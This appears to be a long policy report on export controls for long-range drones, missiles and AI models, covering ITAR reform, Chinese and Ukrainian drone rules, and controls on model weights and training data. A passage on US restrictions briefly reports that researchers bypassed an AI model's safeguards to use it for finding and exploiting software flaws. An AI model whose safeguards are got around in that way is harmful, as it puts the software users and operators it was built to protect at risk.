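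The broadest plans come from a 90-day reform of ITAR that the State Department finished on 28 October. ExecutiveGov reports that the reform produced twelve regulatory actions, eight of them already published. A general licence would pre-approve shipments of specified weapons to a few highly trusted governments. The department also plans to presume approval for qualifying applications that contain no administrative errors, and to decide within 50 days where practicable, down from a target of 60.

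Two smaller changes are in force. The State Department narrowed its controls on some underwater drones from 19 October, as Crowell & Moring report. It also ended its policy of refusing arms exports to Syria and now reviews them case by case, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026).

| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on long-range drones and missiles |
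|---|---|---|
| Commerce, January: wider licence exceptions | In force | Close partners can receive some drones that fly 300 km or more without an individual licence |
| Commerce, 13 August: three-hour threshold | In force | Small, because missile technology controls still apply from 300 km |
| State: underwater drones | In force since 19 October | None |
| State: Syria | In force since 1 October | Applications get a review, but the MTCR's presumption of denial still applies to Category I |
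| State, 1 October: shorter Munitions List | Proposed | Missile category not shortened; most radar altimeters move to Commerce |
| State: general licence, presumption of approval, 50-day target | Planned | Depends on which weapons and countries the department includes |

### China's drone controls

China revised its drone export controls on 19 October, and the changes took effect on 18 November. The commerce ministry issued the revised controls jointly with customs and military authorities, and they cover software and technology as well as hardware, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, gives the thresholds.

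China, like the United States, now sets its main threshold for drone exports at three hours of flight time. A Chinese company needs permission to export a drone that can fly for longer than that beyond the operator's sight. China differs from the United States in how it treats drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours. If they can handle strong gusts, the exporter must file information and obtain a certificate before each shipment. This is a small burden on the company, and it creates a record that could help investigators trace a drone found on a battlefield.

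China's controls on aerosol dispensers, which could spread a chemical or biological agent, are looser than the MTCR's. According to Chen, China's begin above 80 litres and the MTCR's above 20. China's higher threshold exempts many farm drones, presumably intentionally, but a smaller tank could still hold a dangerous quantity of some agents.

China's controls on parts matter most to companies elsewhere, because many drone makers buy Chinese components. The controls cover specially designed autopilots, aircraft engines above 16 kilowatts and turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust. The engine in Iran's Shahed attack drone produces roughly 37 kilowatts, so an equivalent Chinese engine designed for drones would need an export licence.

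China also controls certain radio equipment that lets one ground station direct more than ten aircraft. This is one of the few rules anywhere that takes account of how many drones fly together. It would do little to restrict drones that search for targets on their own and need no ground station.

The ministry promised to approve applications that meet its requirements, so much depends on how officials judge the buyer.

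### Ukraine's slow opening

Ukraine effectively banned arms exports after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 so that its companies would supply its own army first. By April 2026, President Zelensky had said that some factories had up to 50% spare capacity and announced that they could sell the surplus to countries that sign a "Drone Deal" with Kyiv. *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (Livingstone, 2026) also describes a draft memorandum that would bring Ukrainian drone technology into joint ventures in the United States. If one of these ventures improved a weapon in the United States, ITAR would apply to exports of the new version, including exports to Ukraine.

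Under the usual procedure, the defence and foreign ministries, two intelligence agencies and the security service review an application before a commission under the National Security and Defence Council decides, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026). On 1 July the government introduced a fast track, which lets the state export control service issue the permit without the commission if every agency agrees and the weapon is not on a list of critical items. The fast track produced no permits in its first three months. The commission also stopped work for more than a month in the summer after a change of leadership at the council.

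By November the state had reviewed more than 550 export applications and approved over 92% of them, according to *Экспорт оружия по Drone Deal*, a column by Maksym Pastushok of the law firm Truman Legal. The approval rate is misleading because only just over twenty approvals, about 4%, were for finished weapons. Most of the others covered parts, repairs and servicing.

Exporters using the fast track pay a fee before they know the outcome: 20% of the price for finished weapons and technology, or 30% for components. An exporter that added only the 25% profit allowed on domestic orders would lose all of it to the 20% fee. The state can also suspend a permit for up to 30 days if it plans to buy the weapons itself, even if it never buys them. Pastushok warns that a company could then lose both the foreign buyer and the state as customers.

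He adds that the fast track is open only to contracts worth at least 15 million hryvnias, enough for about six FP-1s at the Ukrainian price. Foreign buyers often want a smaller batch to test first. The minimum makes ordinary sales harder and does little to prevent proliferation, since a buyer who wants to copy a drone may need only one.

Moving production abroad would matter more than shipping finished drones. Ukraine will next build drone factories in customer countries, the commission's chairman says in UA.News' *NSDC approved more than 20 applications for export of finished Ukrainian weapons*. Under the fast-track decree, the Ukrainian side generally keeps its intellectual property and must be told of later improvements, but ownership of a new version depends on the companies' contract. Unless the two governments also agree on re-exports, the partner might be able to sell that version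 to countries Kyiv would refuse to supply.

### Europe's national decisions

A European company's exports of civil drones fall under the EU's common dual-use rules, while its weapons exports fall under national rules. Governments must assess each arms sale against eight common criteria, including human rights, regional stability and the risk that the buyer will pass the weapon on. Each government then makes its own decision. If one government has refused a sale, another that wants to approve essentially the same deal within three years must first consult the government that refused, but can still approve it.

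National procedures differ considerably. In Germany, a company needs a permit both to manufacture weapons of war and to export them, and a committee of ministers considers sensitive sales in private. France prohibits arms exports unless the government authorises them, and the prime minister decides on the advice of an interministerial commission. Britain, now outside the EU, applies its own criteria, which are similar to the EU's. It also issues open general licences, which let registered companies export listed goods to listed countries without applying each time. The general licence planned by the United States would work in much the same way.

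These differences matter when a weapon contains parts from several countries. Germany held up the sale of British-assembled Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia for years, and dropped its objection only in January 2024. France and Germany agreed in 2019 that neither would normally block the other's exports if its own parts made up less than 20% of the value. A European missile maker can therefore export more freely by buying fewer parts from a country with strict export rules. Some European companies avoid American components for the same reason. Kliman finds that many European governments are weighing cooperation with Washington against the risk of depending on it, so a restrictive American policy may reduce American influence over European weapons.

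### The companies' case and the case against

Companies argue that slow licensing loses them sales without making anyone safer. In January 2026 an association of uncrewed-vehicle makers asked for changes that would make it easier to develop drones with allies, and in June Anduril publicly called for reform. The State Department largely agrees. According to ExecutiveGov, department officials, like the MTCR reformers, worry about losing allies to foreign suppliers. They add that exports keep American production lines open, lower the price the US military pays and give manufacturers a reason to invest.

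The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has published the most detailed version of the argument. In *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, Embree and Fein (2026) propose a group of trusted allies in three tiers, each with different exemptions from American controls. To join, a country would need export laws comparable to America's, sound security vetting and strong cyber defences. Washington could expel members that stopped meeting the conditions. Embree and Fein would also end the automatic exclusion of missile technology from the AUKUS exemption, because the United States and its allies are short of missiles.

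The proposed conditions for membership are sensible, and stricter than simply requiring a country to be an ally. But speed is a weak reason for taking missile technology off the exclusion list, because Australian and British requests take less than three weeks on average. A better reason is the paperwork in a joint project, where engineers may need approval many times. Expelling a country would also not recover any designs it had already received.

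Critics of lighter licensing worry about re-export. When officials approve each sale, they can ask why a buyer wants more drones than its forces could use. Under a general licence, they approve the category in advance and may learn of such an order only afterwards. The buyer would still need consent to pass the weapons on, but that condition is as hard to enforce for stored drones as for stored missiles.

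Presuming approval could weaken review in another way, because an error-free application shows that the company has a careful compliance department but is not evidence about the buyer. Large contractors can also file perfect paperwork more easily than start-ups, so the change could favour the older firms. Hiring more reviewers, as some members of Congress proposed in 2023, would be a safer way to save time. The AUKUS results suggest this could work, since officials there reached decisions in 16.6 days and still looked at each case.

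Critics also object that weapons makers have too much influence over rules meant to restrain them. In its October proposal, the State Department invited comments on which weapons and parts are now so widely available abroad that they no longer need ITAR control. Companies often know this better than officials do, but they profit if controls are lifted. The department does not always give them what they want, as its refusals over the AUKUS missile list show. Officials would still be wise to check companies' claims about foreign competitors against independent evidence.

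Exporters must report certain political contributions, fees and commissions connected with foreign arms sales, including payments to foreign politicians. In a less noticed proposal, the State Department proposed in June to reduce this reporting (Crowell & Moring, *State Department Proposes ITAR Part 130 Amendments*, 2026). The change would save companies work, but officials would have less information about sales won through bribery, and a corrupt buyer is more likely to pass weapons on.

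### Ordinary sales and strategic capability

Most of the American changes in force in 2026 speed up ordinary trade. Many countries already sell drones that fly for two hours and less than 300 km, and getting parts and accessories such as hinges or goggles sooner will not enable anyone to build a missile. The exception is a change that makes it easier for close partners to buy drones that fly 300 km or more. The risk is modest because most of those partners could buy or build something similar, but a large fleet could have strategic effects.

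The planned general licence could have a much larger effect, depending on what it covers. If it is limited to spare parts and short-range weapons, it will give officials more time to examine riskier sales. If it includes long-range strike drones, it should limit how many can be sold under it, because neither the MTCR's thresholds nor the requirement to notify Congress reliably covers a large order of cheap drones.

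Allowing manufacture abroad would spread strategic capability the most, for the same reason that the MTCR bans exports of Category I factories. Governments should therefore review production agreements individually, even those with allies, and settle re-export rights before production begins.

The US government has not yet decided how far to change its licensing of missile exports. Thomas DiNanno, the official who led the ITAR reform, will next review government-to-government arms sales and how the United States applies the MTCR.

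## Export controls on AI models, software and training data

Customs officers can inspect a drone before it leaves the country, but an engineer can send the file containing the AI model that guides it abroad in minutes. Export laws cover such transfers too, but officials wrote most of the definitions with blueprints and ordinary software in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to AI.

### When a file needs a licence

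AI developers can send learning algorithms, training data and models abroad separately. A learning algorithm is a general procedure by which a computer finds patterns in examples, and the training data are those examples. Training produces a model, which consists mainly of weights, the numbers that store what the computer has learned. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains how the control lists apply to each of the three.

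The lists treat anything intangible as either software or technology. Software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means specific information, such as plans, formulae or test results, and needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that got it listed. Data showing how to get a particular missile beyond 300 km would probably meet this test, but an aerodynamics textbook would not, even though it helps a missile designer. Training data fit best under technology, and a trained model could count as either.

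The exemption for published information and basic research generally extends to software that anyone can buy or download without restriction. Catch-all controls can apply to unlisted software and technology, but Brockmann describes only two triggers: an end use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Neither clearly covers a conventionally armed missile for a buyer in a country without such an embargo, which is what most commercial defence firms want to sell. Some national laws go further, such as US law, which restricts exports of many unlisted goods to military users in China and Russia.

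### One targeting system in four parts

A hypothetical German start-up makes a long-range strike drone and wants an engineering partner in Brazil to improve the drone's targeting. The partner asks for four things.

The learning algorithm is a standard published method that is also used to sort photographs. The start-up can send it without a licence, both because it is in the public domain and because it has too many other uses to be "required" for a weapon. However, if German engineers explain how to tune it for this drone, they are giving technical assistance, which may need a separate licence.

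The labelled battlefield images are harder to classify. Raw footage of a war, much of it on social media, is not specific to the drone. But the start-up's staff have marked radars and missile launchers in it, removed irrelevant pictures and adjusted the rest to match what the drone's thermal camera sees in a dive. Brockmann suggests looking for this kind of growing intention in how a data set is prepared. By the last step, the images probably count as required technology, but it is unclear at which step they began to, since many of the same labels could train software that documents war crimes. Content also matters under American law, where a data set that encodes targeting parameters may be technical data under ITAR, according to a law-firm analysis in the National Law Review (2026).

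The model trained on those images is the clearest case because the start-up made it to guide a listed weapon. That makes it specially designed software, so its weights need a licence, as the drone does. Brockmann notes that many arms makers collect and label their own data, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

The last item began as a general open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. The original needs no export licence, but the version retrained to recognise launchers does, because the start-up has modified it for a weapon, even if nearly all the weights are unchanged. Engineers can often store the changes in a separate file, so the sensitive part may be a few megabytes that the partner adds to its own free copy of the original.

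The law is least clear if the start-up leaves the general model's weights unchanged and only writes instructions and software that connect the model to the drone. The connecting software would probably need a licence, while the model would not. Posting the adapted version online to get around the rules is risky because, according to the National Law Review, improper disclosure may itself violate ITAR.

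### Foreign employees and cloud access

The American deemed-export rule covers disclosures to foreign colleagues within the United States, so an AI company may need a licence to open its code repository to a foreign engineer or to fix a bug with one on a video call. AI firms recruit worldwide, so a start-up that moves from civilian to military work may have to split its teams. The EU's dual-use regulation has no general equivalent. A German start-up could usually let a Brazilian engineer work on controlled files in Munich, but would need a licence to email them to São Paulo.

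The rules on cloud access are less settled. The Brazilian partner might upload its images to a server in another country and get back a list of targets without receiving the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how far the department departed from that view in June 2026.

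On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order followed reports that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and could use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Four days later the department withdrew the order, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

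The order's legal basis was weak. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department can require a licence only for a "release" of technology, and that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Letting an employee handle the weights, however, probably is a release.

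The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But ordinary software can also be reverse-engineered from the version that users run, and the rules still do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the withdrawal left the government free to try again. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

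This dispute may matter less for a weapon's own targeting model. ITAR also covers defence services, which include helping foreigners with a listed weapon, and a company can need approval for such help even if it transfers no files. An American company that ran the targeting for a foreign customer's strike drones would struggle to argue that it was only renting out software.

### What governments have tried

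In January 2020, the United States made an early attempt to control a specific military use of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to send certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. Such software could help find missile launchers, so the control was more directly relevant to strategic weapons than most AI controls are.

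The definition was very narrow. It covered only software that trained a particular type of neural network and met four conditions, one of which was having a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles and houses. Software that had users type commands instead would have been outside the control.

The control was also temporary, lasting a year unless the bureau extended it. The US government was meant to use that time to persuade the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the control. Wassenaar did not meet in 2020 to consider the proposal, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended the control, and did so again the following January. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave the expiry date as 6 January 2023 and listed no later extension. The control therefore appears to have lapsed. If so, the software is still subject to the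 EAR but is not on a control list, and most buyers can get it without a licence.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried a broader approach, a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations, which officials thought no existing model had reached. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one, so each more powerful open-weight release would have reduced the range of closed models that needed a licence.

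The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but it only issued a press release and told staff not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for more than a year (Mondaq, *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*), until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Washington never enforced the control on model weights, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked. It would have done little to control targeting models, because they take far less computing to train than the models it covered.

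Under the November rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia or another arms-embargoed country. The owner of chips already installed abroad needs permission before starting such a service, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift.

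The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, these chips perform roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. They could train a vision model in under an hour if it took 10²¹ operations, a generous allowance for software that recognises vehicles. The rule can therefore hinder a Chinese or Russian company in training a leading general model, but not in improving target recognition.

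The finished weapon needs even less computing power. The Nvidia module in Russia's Lancet drone is far too weak to count as an advanced chip, so only the broader American ban on sending electronics to Russia restricts its export.

Military developers in China also face restrictions on access to advanced chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of some of these chips to China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register still exclude prohibited military users and require buyers to screen their customers to prevent such users from gaining remote access. A Chinese weapons maker would therefore have to use a civilian company to conceal its involvement. None of these restrictions is aimed at firms such as Helsing or Anduril.

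China's commerce and science ministries published their own draft export controls on 16 October 2026. The 23 AI entries would ban the export of six technologies and require licences for 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists high-performance AI agents for defence systems among the proposed bans. Technology that lets several agents work together would need a licence above certain thresholds, and this requirement might cover software that coordinates drones.

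Under MOFCOM's draft rules, exporting a large model's weights would require a licence if the model meets any of three tests: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), or a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and only four had passed the second. The top-ten test could cover many more because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

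The Chinese draft is clearer than American law about access. Using a model through an app or programming interface would not be an export, but installing a restricted model on foreign servers would be. Unusually, the draft could also require a licence to export a model trained on data the state classes as "important", even if the data never left China, though Jincheng Tongda & Neal note an exception for models that use very little such data.

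China's draft export controls would exempt models that are already public, which gives Chinese companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministry says it wants to stop hostile groups from misusing AI against infrastructure and defence industries, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The exemption doesn't serve that aim well, because hostile groups can download public models too.

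| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a maker of long-range weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on specially designed software and required technology | In force in most supplier states | Cover weapon-specific models and probably their training data |
| US control on imagery software | Apparently lapsed in January 2023 | None |
| US control on model weights | Never enforced; removed on 19 November 2026 | None |
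| US order on Mythos and Fable | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 | None now, but a precedent for cutting off access |
| US data-centre rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Limits the training of large general models in embargoed countries |
| Registration of the technologies in China's draft | In force since 16 October 2026 | Chinese exporters must report transfers in advance |
| China's bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Still a proposal on 3 December, according to HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) | None yet |

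### The precedent of encryption

Sceptics of software controls often cite encryption. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption programs as munitions. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which could be exported freely, and volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version back into working software. Meanwhile American companies were selling deliberately weakened products to foreigners. The United States lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

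Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, similarly argues that most controls on AI software would be ineffective and that controls on chips bring limited benefits. She applies the criteria that American law tells officials to consider: whether foreigners are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would slow the technology's spread. Open-weight models have since strengthened her argument about software. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that in tests of hacking ability in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still behind the best closed models but closer to them than earlier open models had been.

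The comparison with encryption works for general models and public algorithms, but less well for a weapon's targeting system. PGP was a complete program that anyone with a home computer could run and check. A stolen targeting model may be useless without the camera, flight computer and airframe it was trained for, and fitting it to a different drone takes engineers and test flights. Encryption also had millions of law-abiding customers, including banks, who pressed for an end to the controls, whereas hardly anyone outside the military needs a model that recognises air-defence radars.

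Anyone who obtains training data can easily copy them, so their protection depends on secrecy and the difficulty of collecting more. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of battlefield drone video. A start-up in a country at peace cannot film similar footage, though it might buy, steal or simulate some. Data go out of date as armies change their vehicles and camouflage, so a company that keeps receiving fresh footage has a lasting advantage over one that obtained a single copy. Governments should treat sharing such footage with foreign companies as an arms export.

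Computing power is the hardest input to copy because it depends on chips from a few factories. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. This concentration gives governments some control over who can train the strongest general models, but almost none over the small models inside today's drones. The general models may in future help with missile design as well as guidance.

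### Suppliers' terms of use

An AI supplier can also refuse to serve weapons developers. Its terms of use apply to domestic and foreign customers, so they can limit even a company that needs no export licence. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how well a supplier can enforce such terms against a government.

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, saying that AI was not reliable enough for the battlefield without strict limits. Early in 2026 the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million deal with the company, labelled it a supply-chain risk and arranged for OpenAI to provide similar classified services, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. On 27 February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A court blocked parts of the government's action a month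 later, but the two sides were still disputing in the summer whether the military could use the models for "all lawful purposes", according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

Anthropic kept its terms, but the Pentagon found another supplier. One company's refusal can delay a military customer and cost it money, but it can block a capability only if every comparable supplier also refuses. Governments can also make refusal expensive. Suppliers can change their policies too, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it dropped its general ban on military uses while keeping its ban on developing weapons.

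Governments may also influence which customers suppliers serve. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it first limited access to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted safety testing but objected to officials choosing the customers. Such vetting is quicker than licensing, but it leaves little public record of why a company was refused access. It also worries allies. According to Mondaq, President Macron warned at that month's G7 summit that if the United States could switch off AI overnight, this would hurt American suppliers as well as their customers.

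A supplier's terms of use work best when the model stays on the supplier's own servers, where staff can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. They are much weaker for downloaded models. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, has no such restriction because its MIT licence lets anyone use and modify it for any purpose.

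## How controls have worked in practice

Most controls on AI are too new to have a track record. Controls on missile and nuclear technology have been around longer, and their record includes attempts by several private suppliers to sell strategic weapons decades before Fire Point and Castelion.

### Private suppliers before 2004

OTRAG, a West German company, set out in the 1970s to launch satellites cheaply by bundling large numbers of simple, identical rocket tubes. About 600 private investors funded the company, according to Reason's *African Deception* (1978). It tested its rockets in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The small test vehicles climbed 20 to 50 km, although some had guidance or component failures. Reason disputed a reporter's 1978 claim that the company was a front for secret West German missile tests.

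The United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany all feared that OTRAG's technology would reach hostile states. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) reports that the company had to leave Zaire in 1979 and moved to Libya, which made the fear more reasonable. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*, Libya wanted a medium-range missile. OTRAG flew tests there in 1980 and withdrew in 1981 under pressure from the West German government. Some of its engineers stayed but achieved little. FAS's *Libya* mentions only one or two rather unsuccessful tests, but a film-maker later found footage of more than 50, so the company may have done more than outsiders knew.

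Diplomacy stopped OTRAG before the MTCR existed. It worked because the company needed a foreign government to lend it a test site.

Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, had already gone to prison in the United States for illegally supplying artillery technology to South Africa. In 1988 his Brussels company began designing a gun for Iraq with a barrel about 150 metres long. He presented it as a way to launch satellites, but it might also have been able to fire shells hundreds of kilometres. British steel companies made the barrel sections after the trade ministry told them they needed no licence. Unknown killers shot Bull in March 1990. The following month British customs seized eight sections at Teesport, but Iraq already had most of the barrel. Bull's team had fired a smaller gun but never finished the large one.

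The Condor II was a much bigger project. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq wanted a missile that could carry 500 kg more than 1,000 km, and Iraq agreed to pay about three-quarters of the cost. More than 150 West European engineers and twenty firms worked on it, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation. A Swiss-based group called Consen managed the technical work, while the West German company MBB supplied guidance systems and Italy's SNIA supplied motors. By 1990 Argentina had a factory and five prototypes. The missile never flew, and its guidance still had major faults when work ended.

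Several of the suppliers' governments helped found the MTCR in 1987, but the regime made little difference at first. The Los Angeles Times' *3rd World Missiles Linked to German, Italian Firms* cited a German report that Consen had hired more than a dozen senior MBB experts, who kept using MBB's offices. The Pentagon barred SNIA from working with two American defence firms for six months, apparently without effect, then lifted the ban, apparently because it saw SNIA as a promising partner in missile defence. A British minister said that his country had licensed no goods known to be for the Condor (Hansard, 1991), but this assurance did not cover goods whose purpose the exporter had hidden.

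The project then came under several pressures. In 1988 American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, who later admitted illegally exporting 436 pounds (198 kg) of a carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. In 1989 Egypt left the project and Iraq withdrew its money. One estimate cited by NTI put the cost of continuing alone at $6.6 billion or more for Argentina, where prices were rising by 40% a month. Washington told President Menem that he risked losing American credit. He cancelled Consen's contract in August 1990, and the programme had officially ended by November, according to a CIA report cited by FAS. The United States later agreed to sell Argentina advanced computers and nuclear technology.

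One historian quoted by NTI thinks Helmy's indictment broke up the supply network. The timing is consistent with this, but even if the network had survived, Argentina could hardly have finished the missile without Iraqi money.

A. Q. Khan's nuclear network lasted much longer. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s and used them to enrich uranium for Pakistan. From the late 1980s he sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Private workshops and trading companies did much of the work. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts, and its managers said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

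Licensing officers seldom saw a suspicious order, because A. Q. Khan's network divided the centrifuge into parts that looked ordinary on their own and had the work done in countries with weak controls. Western intelligence services eventually infiltrated the network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, where officials seized the cargo. Two months later Libya renounced its nuclear programme, but Iran, North Korea and Pakistan kept what they had gained from the network. Libya had received a warhead design but had not enriched a significant amount of uranium.

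OTRAG, Bull and the Condor's European suppliers all worked for foreign governments, which gave their own governments a reason to stop them. Fire Point and Castelion work mainly for governments that want their missiles. The older cases are therefore a better guide to what happens when such firms export than to what they can build at home.

### Whether the MTCR slowed missile programmes

Supporters of the MTCR often cite the Condor II as a success for the regime. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, Spector (2018) also credits diplomacy based on the regime with helping to end programmes in Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan and with impeding India's long-range rockets in the 1990s. He acknowledges that outside events helped in almost every case. The Arms Control Association goes further, arguing that the Argentine, Brazilian, Libyan and South African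 decisions owed at least as much to domestic politics and reduced regional tensions as to the MTCR.

Nobody can observe what these countries would have done without the MTCR. During its first decade, the Cold War ended, apartheid collapsed and several military governments gave way to civilian ones. Anyone who simply compared missile programmes before and after 1987 would credit the regime with the effects of these political changes.

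Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, used statistics to separate some of these influences in 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. He found that a country was more likely to acquire ballistic missiles if more of its neighbours had them. Air-defence missiles also raised the probability, partly because a ballistic missile could get past a rival's defences when aircraft might not. Norms arising from the MTCR lowered the probability, but by less than neighbours' missiles raised it. This is the best statistical evidence that the MTCR mattered, although the data cover only its first ten years and much else changed as the norms spread.

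*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017) listed all the ballistic missiles that countries held in May 2017 and examined how they had spread. It concluded that the regime had slowed proliferation and kept new missile powers to fairly basic designs. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts also think the regime stopped many countries from progressing beyond the Scud, a Soviet missile based on 1950s technology. But some countries may also have stayed with Scuds because they were cheap and good enough.

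The MTCR did much worse at limiting cruise missiles than ballistic missiles. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* reports that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental ballistic missiles in the late 1980s, and only four were candidates in 2012. Over the same 25 years, more countries invested in cruise missiles, which the MTCR also covers. Karp attributes this to simpler technology, new uses, and the example of leading MTCR members, which repeatedly used cruise missiles in war. Because investment in cruise missiles spread, a general fall in demand for weapons cannot explain why fewer countries were candidates for intercontinental ballistic missiles.

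Armed drones are the closest thing to an experiment on export controls. The United States refused most requests for them, and until 2011 only three countries had any. China then began to export them. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann count 18 more countries that acquired armed drones by 2019, 11 of which bought from China. Their statistical study of the years 1994 to 2019, *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), found that before 2011 a country's form of government made no significant difference to whether it sought or obtained armed drones. Afterwards non-democracies, which could now buy from China, became significantly more likely to do both.

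This pattern suggests that a shortage of sellers had held these buyers back until one capable supplier was willing to sell. The Acronym Institute had warned that restricting supply without reducing demand makes it more profitable for someone else to enter the market. Members have also been lax about sharing information. A US audit in 2002 found that 65% of them were not reporting refused exports on time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. Without those reports, a member could unknowingly approve a sale that another had refused.

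Even sympathetic researchers describe the regime's effect as delay. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, argues that it slowed missile programmes dramatically by making them more expensive and politically difficult. Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, thinks the regime may weaken a state's determination for a time but cannot prevent the state from eventually building missiles. Delay can hurt a company more than a state, because a start-up that waits two years for a motor ingredient may run out of investors' money, whereas North Korea could keep paying its engineers through decades of embargo.

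### Violations involving files and know-how

*Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (Héau and Brockmann, 2024) collects 22 cases in which missile-related knowledge or software crossed a border illegally, or may have, and examines four in detail. Most of the public cases are American, because the United States controls more kinds of transfer than other countries and publicises its prosecutions. The collection therefore shows how violations happen but not how common they are in other countries.

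Between 2012 and 2019, staff at 3D Systems, an American 3D-printing company, emailed design files for military electronics and spacecraft parts to a subsidiary in China, which helped prepare routine price quotes. The email system backed up the files to a server in Germany, and two employees in the United States with foreign citizenship could also open controlled data. The company had no licence for any of this. The government alleged 151 violations, and the company accepted penalties of up to $27 million. Investigators found no sign that anyone had meant to help a foreign missile programme.

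In Norway, a professor worked with a Chinese doctoral student on the control of hypersonic aircraft. Norway expelled both in 2015. A district court ruled that they had been doing basic research, which is exempt, but an appeal court disagreed in the professor's case. It found that the offence was the research collaboration, not the published articles. The student had previously belonged to a research centre linked to China's missile forces, and the joint articles were in his application for a residence permit. A more careful reading of the application could have prevented the transfer.

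Jonathan Soong worked for an American non-profit research body, where his job included running the procedure that screened customers for export compliance. A Chinese university with ties to missile programmes wanted software for analysing flight tests. The university was on a US restricted list, so Soong illegally sold the software through an intermediary and arranged for the university to receive the passcodes. He was sentenced to 20 months in prison.

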